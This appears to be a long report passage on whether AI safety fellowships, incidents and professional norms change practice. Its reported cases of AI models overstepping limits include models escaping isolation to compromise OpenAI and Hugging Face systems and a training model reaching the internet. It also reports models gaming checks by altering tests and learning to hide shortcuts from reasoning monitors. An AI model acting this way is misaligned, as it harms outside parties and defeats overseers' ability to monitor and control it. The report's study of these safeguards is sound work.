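|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | No | 30% |
| 65–69 | No | 35% |
| 70–74 | Yes | 50% |
| 75–79 | Yes | 55% |

On both sides of the cutoff, the share rises by about one percentage point for each extra point of score. At a score of 70, the line for rejected applicants reaches 38 percent and the line for admitted applicants reaches 48 percent, so the estimated effect of admission is 10 percentage points. Subtracting one middle group's share from the other's would have given 15 percentage points. A recruitment page that reported only the admitted applicants' outcomes would have shown 50 percent or more.

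The method assumes that applicants just below 70 are much like those just above it, which is reasonable because selection is noisy. According to MATS, information from applications explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows in three past programs. The true connection is probably somewhat stronger, because mentors rated only people who had been admitted.

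Single cohorts are too small for this. With 20 people on each side of the cutoff, a simple comparison of 48 percent with 38 percent would have a margin of error of about 31 points, so the result would be compatible with anything from a 21-point loss to a 41-point gain. An evaluator would need about 380 people on each side for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and more if the analysis involved fitting lines. ARENA takes about 30 people at a time and MATS about 120, and only some of them are close to the cutoff. The auditor therefore recommended pooling data from several programs, which would make it harder to draw conclusions about any one program.

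Real admissions also involve more than a single score. At MATS, the clearest numerical cutoff decides who may apply to mentors, but mentors almost never pick people who only just cleared it. Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff wouldn't measure the fellowship's effect, because almost nobody in either group took part. An evaluator would have to use the mentors' ranked lists or the roughly 63 people on the 2026 waiting list.

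Some applicants who narrowly miss a place will get in the following year or join another fellowship, which would shrink the measured gap between accepted and rejected applicants even if fellowships work well. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 applicants in 2026, about 26 percent, had applied before.

Displacement has the opposite effect. Suppose that 43 percent of both fellows and near misses would have found jobs in the field without the program. If the program helps five in every hundred fellows take jobs from near misses, the shares become 48 and 38 percent. The evaluator would measure a gain of 10 points even though the number of people in the field had not changed. The near-miss comparison addresses the first of the two tests. Only employers can provide evidence for the second, for example by saying whom they would have hired instead.

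The result also covers only borderline applicants, not everyone admitted. An organizer at ML4Good, another training program, objected that he expects the three best participants out of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined. The auditor replied to another commenter's similar point that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Nobody in the discussion had data to settle this. The estimate is still useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60.

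### The case against waiting for better evidence

Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS and took part in its pilot, replied that the program mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, even if some of them would have entered the field without it. He argued that the best applicants would take a full-time job if they were offered one, so choosing a fellowship suggests they had no better option at the time.

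Speed could matter a great deal if, as Kidd believes, only a few years remain before AI matches people at most tasks. The auditor pointed out that an evaluator could measure it by comparing how long fellows and near misses take to get their first job in the field. So far the evidence on speed consists of alumni's own estimates. In the 2024 survey, 10 percent said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months.

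Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed, unpublished evaluations of MATS. He thinks outside evaluators may lack the technical knowledge to judge which research reduces risk, and that the final goal of preventing a catastrophe can't be observed in the near term. He would still welcome an independent evaluator for the field, and would fund one himself if that didn't create a conflict of interest. The unpublished evaluations may well be good, but nobody outside the funder can check whether they used a comparison group, and applicants and other donors can't learn from them.

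His objections to randomizing admissions were more practical. Mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and the best mentors would not want to work with people picked by lottery. Weaker fellows would waste the time of mentors, who are scarcer than good applicants. The most important results also take six to 18 months to appear.

These drawbacks are real, but they apply to an experiment on future applicants. The near-miss comparison can use old application scores and what applicants have done since, so no mentor has to accept anyone new and most of the long wait has already passed. Past applicants might need to give fresh consent for this use of their data. After the audit appeared, ML4Good published its own impact assessment and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

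### AI Safety Camp and a conference in Australia

AI Safety Camp paid for an outside assessment and published it in full. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin traced the careers of 101 people who had attended three earlier camps. Twenty-one had no AI publications before the camp and at least one afterward, not counting work from the camp itself. After excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, Holton and Yagudin judged that eight of the 101 people, or 7.9 percent, had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

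They also surveyed participants from all the camps. Only 24 of the 249 replied, and 17 of them (71 percent) worked on AI safety or had a side project in it. Just four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, which is 1.6 percent of all participants if nobody else would have said so.

Holton and Yagudin settled on 5 to 10 percent, which implied a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher. The result surprised Holton, who had expected to find almost no one whose career the camp had really changed. The estimate relies on judging what each person would otherwise have done, without rejected applicants for comparison, and people who sign up are already interested in AI safety. The camp's organizers commissioned the work and commented on a draft, and Arb Research's directors are themselves alumni. Even so, 8 percent is far below the 80 percent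 inferred from other programs' placement figures, although those programs are longer and take people closer to employment.

The closest thing to a controlled study is *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees* (Fodor and Tidmarsh, 2024). EAGx conferences bring together people interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and a common route into AI safety. The study surveyed 38 attendees before a 2023 conference in Melbourne and again six months later, along with 40 people from the same community who did not attend. It compared how much each group had changed on 20 measures, such as events attended, time since last applying for a relevant job, and the priority people gave to AI risk.

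Only donations showed a statistically significant difference. They fell among non-attendees and held steady among attendees, which Fodor and Tidmarsh attribute mainly to a few large donors who give once a year. Both groups stayed almost the same on everything else.

This is weak evidence that the conference had no effect. A colleague of one commenter calculated that a study of this size had about a 23 percent chance of detecting a modest difference, and would have needed about 200 people in each group for an 80 percent chance. The groups also differed from the start. For example, attendees had an average of 13 friends in the movement, while non-attendees had five. The events team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports EAGx conferences, replied that it mainly hopes to change the plans of a few people, which would not show up in averages. A weekend conference is also much less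 intensive than a three-month fellowship. But the study took only about 100 hours of work and 4,000 Australian dollars, so a lack of money hardly explains why larger programs have not tried something similar.

### Taking a job and changing a practice

Even if a program passed both tests, and its alumni held jobs that nobody as good would otherwise have filled, their employers might still test and release AI systems as before. None of these surveys or assessments measured whether a company adopted a safety practice because it had hired someone from a fellowship.

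Evidence about alumni's jobs suggests that the route is narrow. The people MATS interviewed said that frontier companies separate safety research from the work of building its results into products. Companies usually fill the product jobs with their own engineers, who already know the systems. Fellows are more likely to join as researchers, outside the teams that prepare a model for release. They could still affect those teams by inventing a test that the company adopts, or by applying the kinds of pressure available to employees.

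Some alumni do work outside safety teams at these companies. Clay put the number at about 30 of his 647, or 4.5 percent. They might bring better habits to ordinary engineering or help their employers build more capable models faster, and it's not possible to tell which from their job titles. Alumni who start organizations such as Apollo could also change company practice from outside, by developing tests and running them on the companies' models.

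Company records could show whether any of this happens. An evaluator could compare teams that hired a fellowship graduate with similar teams that hired someone else at about the same time, counting how many of each team's releases had a test report before and after the new hire arrived.

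## The view that failures change minds where arguments do not

Some of Gates's interviewees, and the skeptics in the eight-week debate on AI risk, wanted to see failures or dangerous abilities in real systems first. People who hold the third view believe them. Practitioners learn early that systems often don't behave as expected, so they trust what they have seen a system do more than an argument about what a future one might do. If so, a single failure in a system they know could persuade them more than years of argument.

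### Hinton and Bengio

The best-known changes of mind in the field, those of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, date from 2023. The two shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. He said in interviews that he had long expected computer models to improve by becoming more like the brain. After seeing large language models such as GPT-4, he came to think they might already have a better way of learning than the brain does, because they hold far more knowledge than a person with far fewer connections, and many copies of one model can share what each learns.

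Bengio had known the arguments about AI risk for years, partly through a book by Stuart Russell, but thought the danger was remote. He has said that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, changed his mind.

Both men were alarmed by how well the systems worked, and neither describes a failure. Their accounts therefore support the claim that researchers trust what they have seen, but not the claim that only an accident will change their minds. Argument may also have played a role for Bengio, since ChatGPT's fluency might have meant something quite different to him if he had never heard why a very capable system could be dangerous.

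Both men acted on their new views. Hinton gave up his job, though he also cited his age, 75, as a reason, and Bengio moved his research toward AI safety. But two famous researchers who changed their minds can't show how often a capable system has that effect, and LeCun saw the same systems and continued to dismiss the fears.

### Stories about one's own system

Nobody can arrange a real accident for an experiment, so *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested invented stories about harm from the practitioner's own system. The idea came from observing a technology organization that wanted all its staff to adopt responsible AI (RAI). Between April and November 2023, the researchers sat in on 11 meetings and four working sessions, about 22 hours in all, and interviewed five people.

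The organization had a committed governance team that wrote templates, provided training and coached people through each step. The data scientists mostly ignored the team. One filled in a design template but skipped the sections on fairness and validation. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if she had to. One team completed them after the fact, to show clients that it had complied. One data scientist, when the researchers asked about possible concerns, immediately said that the project had none.

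Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage was part of the reason some practitioners assumed responsible AI had nothing to do with them. The coverage had concentrated on bias by race and gender, and their models involved neither. This is a problem for the view that failures change minds, because practitioners had already heard about many failures. Those failures didn't change their minds because they had happened in other people's systems.

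The researchers therefore looked for stories that would be harder to dismiss, which they called "sticky stories". They decided the stories should be surprising, concrete, severe, relevant to the reader's own work, and diverse, covering many kinds of harm and many kinds of people. In one example, a system that schedules building maintenance learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible elevator, and keeps postponing its repairs. The elevator breaks down during the annual shareholder meeting and traps a disabled employee for hours.

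A language model wrote the stories from a description of each participant's project. The researchers also compared 120 sticky stories with 120 ordinary ones that a model had written from a simple prompt. They used a language model to rate the stories, and had checked its ratings against their own. It rated 78 percent of the sticky stories as surprising, compared with 35 percent of the ordinary ones. It rated slightly fewer of the sticky stories as relevant, 89 percent compared with 98 percent, because some were too dramatic to relate to.

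For the main experiment, the researchers wanted people with little interest in responsible AI, who seldom volunteer for studies of it, so they advertised a study about evaluating machine learning. They screened 291 responses. The 29 people with usable results each did two tasks from Microsoft's impact assessment template, looking for possible harms from one of their own projects. Everyone did the first task without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned each person either sticky stories or ordinary ones of similar length.

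| Average per person | Ordinary group, first task | Ordinary group, with stories | Sticky group, first task | Sticky group, with stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 7.5 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Categories of harm not listed in the first task | n/a | 0.31 | n/a | 1.38 |

People who saw sticky stories spent twice as long on the second task as those who saw ordinary ones, and listed one more harm each. Their time tripled from the first task to the second, but that overstates the effect because this group happened to be faster on the first task. We would also expect some of the gain in new categories from any story about an unfamiliar kind of harm, since it gives the reader something new to write down.

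One participant, who worked on code generation and thought its potential for social harm was very low, spent two minutes on the first task and listed nothing. The sticky stories at first seemed "very implausible" to this participant, but led them to accept that a model can be biased toward code written by English speakers. For the five of the 29 participants who already promoted responsible AI at work, the type of story made little difference to how many harms they found.

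Two months later, the researchers emailed 25 participants to ask what they had done since, and nine replied. The six who had seen sticky stories described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection, checking data for safety before training on it, and setting stricter labeling standards. Of the three who had seen ordinary stories, one had changed nothing and two described only plans, though one of those two had shared what they learned with their employer's responsible AI team.

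Nobody checked these replies, and people who had changed something had more reason to answer. The results from the session itself are stronger because they compare observed behavior between groups, which none of the studies of conversations with AI researchers did. But participants were filling in a form for an hour while a researcher listened, and their behavior may not carry over to a working day with a deadline.

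### OpenAI from July to November 2026

Few stories are more relevant to practitioners than an accident at their own company. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of the models' safeguards reduced for the test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, as well as parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

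The company's leaders sounded quite different in public. *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, calling the attack "indicative of the times we are in". Sam Altman, the chief executive, said on a podcast that it was the first security incident he had felt viscerally, and that AI development might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. *Сем Альтман прагне уповільнити темпи розвитку штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, contrasts this with 2023, when Altman criticized an open letter calling for a pause, saying it missed most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. He had heard the arguments then, so his change of tone is what we would expect if this view is right.

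A second warning came on August 7, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety rules. A model at that level could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. The company slowed work on Astra, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

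OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) names both events as reasons for a broader slowdown. Right after the July incident, the company stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then restarted them case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning (training through rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at publication.

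The same statement said that automated monitors would now cover all reinforcement learning and testing in which models above a certain level of ability used tools. The monitors used about 20 percent as much computing power as the models they monitored. If a monitor flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff couldn't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the work.

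The next incident came on September 20, when a model in training gained limited access to the internet. The fullest account is *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞. The monitoring system detected the access within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but the work did not stop for about another two and a half hours. If the August rule covered this alert, staff overran the limit by about two hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

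During that pause, on September 28, OpenAI also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior.

In October OpenAI announced that it would cut off internet access during the training of frontier models (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, collected the new rules. They divide a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and require a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI now relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust training alone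 to prevent harm. A central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

The 35 seconds are counted from when someone gives the order, so a faster switch would not have helped much in September if most of the delay came from deciding whether to use it. Another of the rules might have helped, because work now stops automatically when monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet.

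### What outsiders can check

Few of these changes are visible from outside the company:

| Change at OpenAI | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|
| Postponing GPT-6.1 Astra | The company did not release the model at that time |
| Disclosing further incidents | Published reports |
| The August and September pauses, wider monitoring, offline training, the 35-second stop | OpenAI's own account |
| Written safety arguments before training, with a veto for senior leaders | Guidelines that the company was still putting into practice in late September |

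The last row comes from guidelines that OpenAI published during the September pause. They ask for "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls these an "aspirational north star". According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (in Chinese), a colleague outside the team would write a dissenting report, any senior leader reviewing the case could veto the run, and the leaders in charge of the run would answer for safety in their performance reviews. These guidelines were mostly plans in September, but if OpenAI follows them, they could change practice more than a short pause does.

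The pauses halted OpenAI's main training runs, but they still count as self-reported action. OpenAI's account is more believable where it is embarrassing, as with the slow response on September 20. Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports on the July incident, so outsiders can check what went wrong, but those reports don't show whether staff follow the November rules.

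### Changed beliefs or fear of the consequences

An incident can change practice without changing anyone's mind about AI. It exposes a company to lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, and an executive who thought the risks of AI were exaggerated would still want to avoid all three. If companies change mainly to avoid these consequences, a failure that stays secret or harms nobody outside the company should change practice much less than one in the news.

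OpenAI was under pressure. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that executives at other AI companies demanded a fuller explanation within days of the incident becoming public. OpenAI also already had legal duties to consider, and in May it had published a document explaining how its safety practices matched new requirements in California and the European Union. In August the White House sent the leading companies a draft framework for testing frontier models.

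The timing of some later announcements also looks convenient. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI was open to slowing down, days after a researcher resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing. The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026) points out that this was also weeks before a summit between the American and Chinese presidents. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra became public a day before AI executives met President Trump. But so much happened that autumn that almost any decision would have fallen close to some political event. There is also a small piece of evidence on the other side. thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* reports that when Altman visited Congress in August and reporters asked whether Hugging Face had come up, he answered "not really".

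Commercial motives could lead AI companies to exaggerate danger or to abandon caution. Сизов notes that large AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate how dangerous their systems are, which makes their warnings hard to separate from their financial interests. In a TechCrunch podcast discussion that appears in Chinese in 李 (2026), *Sam Altman 突然改口“AI要减速”！*, the hosts doubted that OpenAI's caution would survive its need to earn revenue, raise money and perhaps go public. But OpenAI says that its new controls caused great cost and delay, in addition to the computing power it now uses for monitoring. It's hard to see these costs as pure publicity. They show that OpenAI wanted to avoid another incident, though it might have wanted this because it feared its models or its regulators.

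Comparing OpenAI's responses to similar failures before and after July gives a better clue. In September the company disclosed six more cases of misbehavior by its models, the earliest from the previous October. In October and again in January, models had sent data to public websites without asking the user. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) mentions no pause in training after either case. On September 20 a model again made unauthorized contact with the outside world, and this time the company stopped its most advanced training for 11 days.

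OpenAI had clearly become less tolerant of this kind of failure. The July incident is the obvious explanation, but other things had also changed. The models had become more capable, and the company had disclosed the six cases only four days earlier, so another lapse would have looked especially bad.

Some of the slowdown would probably have happened without the July incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model that reached the Critical level, even if the company didn't plan to release it. Astra's rating alone was therefore a reason for stricter security and slower work. The incident better explains changes that apply regardless of a model's rating, such as isolating research systems from the internet. A company can also slow down without a failure of its own. Anthropic said that no specific incident had prompted its decision in November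 to delay training its next model.

Even if the July incident changed beliefs at OpenAI, it may not have changed everyone's in the same way. Many security experts said that basic precautions would have prevented incidents like these. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company's controls had been inadequate and that its models had advanced faster than it expected. An engineer who blamed a badly secured network and one who blamed increasingly uncontrollable models could both support training offline, but they would disagree about whether it was safe to train a more capable model once the network was fixed.

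Altman's public statements don't settle which lesson he drew. In mid-September he said that people's fears about AI were justified and that safety should not depend on what rivals do, as Constantin (2026) reported in *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says*. On October 5, days after training resumed, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* that he had argued AI's benefits justified some harm. By November 30 he wanted limits on how far superintelligent AI could outstrip people, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. A person can hold all of these opinions at once, but they would be a poor guide to what OpenAI did in the same period, when it kept tightening its rules for research.

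Publishing failures is useful for spreading safety practices, whether companies change because of exposure or practitioners have to see what a system like their own can do. Since September, any OpenAI employee has been able to propose an incident for disclosure. The company says it will publish incidents that are ready within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, although legal and security obligations can delay the details. These reports expose failures to the public and give engineers at other companies an example closer to their own systems than most news stories about AI.

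## The view that professional norms change practice

The fourth view is that practice depends mostly on what people expect of their colleagues. An engineer who reads about an accident at another company also learns what people there consider unacceptable. Machine learning researchers compare new methods with older ones and cite the work they build on because reviewers would object if they didn't, whether or not anyone has explained why doing so is valuable. If testing models for dangerous abilities became equally ordinary, even people with no interest in safety would do it.

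A norm can also spread without a separate conversation with each person, because newcomers pick it up from those around them. Supporters can point to biologists, who agreed in the 1970s to limit some of their own genetic experiments, and to how much people on both sides of the eight-week debate on AI risk valued their own peers' opinions.

### Codes, beliefs and norms

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a social norm because they expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe that enough others think they ought to follow it, and may disapprove if they don't (a normative expectation). On this account, people's behavior changes if those expectations change.

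If a company's handbook tells every team to test a model before release, the company has a written code. Its engineers have a shared belief if they all privately think the rule is a good one. They may still skip the test if each assumes that other teams skip it and that nobody will mind. The company has a working norm once its engineers expect other teams to run the test and expect complaints if they don't run it themselves. An engineer who would run it regardless of what others did is acting on conviction and doesn't need the norm.

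Rewriting the handbook or persuading the engineers one at a time in private would not change these expectations, but letting them see that other teams run the test might. The distinction also affects what a survey can measure. The researchers who told Zhang and colleagues that they favored ethics review before publication were reporting a belief. To detect a norm, the survey would have needed questions about what respondents expected their colleagues to do, and what those colleagues would think of someone who published without a review.

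### The ACM code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, updated its code of ethics in 2018 for the first time since 1992. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether reading the code changes what developers say they would do. Its participants were 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience.

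Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code. They showed this group a short version of the code and linked to the full text. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 scenarios, most of them based on questions developers had posted online, about issues such as collecting user data and being honest with a customer. For each scenario, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

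The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or for professionals. This result held when the researchers left out students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the company's page. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran software that detected an official test and cut pollution only during the test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code would have written such software, as would 21 of the 56 who had not. Yet 100 of the 105 said ethical behavior was definitely or probably important for success in an organization.

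A null result on hypothetical choices can mislead in several ways. With about 50 professionals in each group, the study needed a gap of roughly 27 percentage points in a single scenario to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. In one question about intellectual property, 71 percent of professionals with the code and 50 percent of those without it chose the same action. A gap that size could easily occur by chance in at least one of 22 comparisons, but the code could also have had a real effect that the study was too small to confirm. The comparison group also received a reminder about ethics, so the experiment compared the code with general encouragement rather than with no prompt.

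The answers also measured only intentions, which change more easily than behavior. That would be a serious weakness if the result had been positive. It matters less here, because a document that doesn't change even people's stated intentions is unlikely to change their behavior under pressure from a manager.

The experiment provides much less evidence about norms. Participants had no real colleagues, and nobody in the imaginary company would see whether they followed the code. Only 39 of the 105 professionals already knew that the ACM had a code, so few could have expected other developers to follow it. McNamara and colleagues also cite research in other fields, where six studies found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code and two found no effect. The experiment's result is evidence against just handing people a code, as many organizations do.

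A side finding fits the view that failures change minds. When the researchers asked afterward whether they had recognized any news stories, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of the 19 would have written the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 students would have. The comparison covers only students because just one professional mentioned the scandal. Knowledge of the story was not randomly assigned, and students who follow such news may be more scrupulous to begin with.

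### Impact statements at NeurIPS

A conference has more power over researchers than a professional society does, because their careers depend on getting papers accepted. In 2020 NeurIPS told authors to add a section on the broader impact of their work, covering good and bad consequences for society. Abuhamad (2020) pointed out in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* that such statements were familiar elsewhere in research but new to NeurIPS.

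The statement did not count toward the page limit. The organizers asked reviewers to check that it was adequate, but would not reject a paper because of the statement alone.

Authors complied, at least in form. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) gathered 1,898 statements into a public dataset. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), a close reading of 300 of them, found that authors discussed effects on privacy, jobs, the environment, efficiency and the robustness of systems. Authors differed in how specific and certain they were, and some recommended ways to reduce harm.

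An effect on the research itself is harder to find. Authors submitted the statement with a finished paper, after they had chosen the problem, collected the data and run the experiments. The clearest changes came from a separate ethics review, which *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes. The organizers sent ethics advisers 13 papers that reviewers had flagged but rated highly on technical merit. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove problematic data sets.

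Removing a data set is a real change in observed behavior. But the advisers' review changed or stopped only 11 papers in a year when the conference published almost 1,900. The review also began with a reviewer's objection rather than the author's own reflection. Some authors may also have dropped a harmful idea before submitting because they knew they would have to write about it, but nobody could see that in the statements.

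The official guidance was short, and authors did not know how reviewers would judge their statements. Many wanted examples. In Bicchieri's terms, they could expect everyone else to write a statement, but had little idea what their peers would consider a bad one. These conditions encouraged people to write something but did little to make them think hard about it.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, which includes a question about whether the paper discusses possible negative effects on society. A checklist takes less time to fill in and gives reviewers something definite to look at, but the answers are still self-reported. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), a study of a similar checklist in language research, found that 47.5 percent of accepted papers were reported to link to their code. The estimate fell to 32.8 percent after adjusting for the rate of false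 answers. Checking whether an author has thought properly about harm is much harder than checking for a link, which takes seconds, so a "yes" to the question about negative effects deserves less trust.

### Sharing code

The field's best-measured attempt to establish a norm is the effort to get researchers to share their code. Sharing code lets other researchers check a result, though for some dangerous abilities it could do more harm than good. This norm is useful as evidence here because anyone can count how many papers share code.

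In 2019 NeurIPS began to expect authors to share code, without requiring it. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on the conference's program, compared the results with those of the previous year and of ICML:

| Conference | Policy on code | Papers with code at submission | Accepted papers with code in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may submit it | Not given | Under 50% |
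| ICML 2019 | Strongly encouraged, and considered in decisions | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected but not required, for new algorithms tested in experiments | 40% | 74.4% |

*What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (2023) covers a longer period and puts the share of NeurIPS papers with code at 27.6 percent in 2016 and above 60 percent from 2019 onward. It attributes the jump to the conference's program. Its data on a robotics conference and a control conference, which did not explicitly encourage authors to submit code, allow a rough comparison. Code sharing grew at both, so part of the rise at NeurIPS would probably have happened anyway. But between 2016 and 2021, a NeurIPS paper was still about ten times as likely to come with code as a paper at the robotics conference, and 20 times as likely as one at the control conference. Much of that gap must reflect older differences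 between the fields.

At ICML in 2019, 43 percent of accepted papers had code at submission, compared with 67 percent in the final version. The authors who added code did so after acceptance, when it could no longer help them get in. Some were presumably keeping a promise to reviewers. Others may have thought that colleagues would expect the code, or wanted more people to build on their work. These motives are all closer to a professional norm than to fear of rejection.

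The norm has since weakened. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, counted how many papers at five leading conferences had public code from 2021 to 2025. After years of growth, the share of papers with public code fell at all five in 2025, including NeurIPS, and at two of them the decline had begun in 2023. They found that the share was usually between 40 and 50 percent, depending on the conference. Their method differs from those of the earlier studies, so these figures can't be compared directly with the earlier 74.4 percent. The share fell even though more of the papers were on topics that call for experiments, where code is most useful.

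It is unclear why it fell. Hicsonmez and colleagues list the usual reasons for withholding code: nobody had time to tidy it, the person who wrote it has left, or the company wants to keep it from competitors. None of these is new, although secrecy may have become more valuable. NeurIPS still encourages researchers to share code but doesn't require reviewers to read it, and nobody checks that the links lead to code. Some lead to pages that have promised the code "soon" for more than a year. On Bicchieri's account, a small decline could grow because each researcher who sees others withholding their code has less reason to expect disapproval for doing the same.

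A few researchers do express disapproval of papers without code. Hicsonmez and colleagues know of some who refuse to compare their results with any such paper, which therefore loses a citation. Sharing code may also be rewarded, since papers with code had more than twice as many citations on average as those without. But better-funded or more careful teams may both share more code and write more influential papers, so sharing code may not explain the difference.

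### Leaving a model's reasoning alone

The newest of these norms is specifically about safety. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A model told to make a program pass its tests might write that it will alter the tests instead of fixing the program. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a second model, which read the first model's reasoning and actions, was very successful at catching such tricks.

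The norm is to leave a model's written reasoning out of the scoring during training, however bad it looks, because a model that loses points for describing a trick can stop describing it and still use it. Developers can still penalize the model for altering tests.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) made the concern public that July. Its 41 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn. They asked only that developers of frontier models consider how their decisions would affect the ability to monitor a model's reasoning. The list of names may have mattered as much as the wording, because it let a researcher at one company see that senior people at its rivals thought the reasoning worth protecting, an expectation that an internal memo can't create.

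OpenAI has a stricter policy against scoring a model's reasoning directly, and Google also says it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic's position was less clear at first. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says Claude Opus 4's reasoning was exposed during training because people inside the company were unsure whether they wanted to avoid this at all.

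All three companies have since reported breaking the rule by accident. At Anthropic, a technical error exposed the reasoning to scoring in about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models, one of which had already been affected by a separate error. Redwood Research praised OpenAI for seeming to have avoided the problem, but OpenAI later found, using a new automated system, that it had made the same mistake with several released models. OpenAI found no clear damage to monitoring, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed.

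Google's accident produced the best evidence for the norm. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with taking shortcuts | Fell by 61% |
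| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. In a similar run where the scoring system could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the decline. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so monitoring had become less reliable but not useless. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) used the episode to explain why Google leaves the reasoning alone. Dragan had also co-written the joint paper, which had 41 authors.

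The companies have disclosed that they scored the reasoning, and they treat doing so as an error to be explained, which is what we would expect if they regard the rule as binding. But outsiders know about the breaches only through these disclosures, so they could not tell a company that secretly scored the reasoning on purpose from one that followed the rule.

Agreement did not prevent the accidents. Redwood Research guesses that many teams at Anthropic were building training tasks at the same time, and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It suggests that someone could have read 100 random samples of what the scoring system received. That check would miss an error present in 8 percent of cases only about one time in 4,000, but it would almost certainly have missed Anthropic's earlier error, which affected fewer than one sample in 10,000. Redwood Research estimates that one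 person could have built a more reliable process in a couple of weeks.

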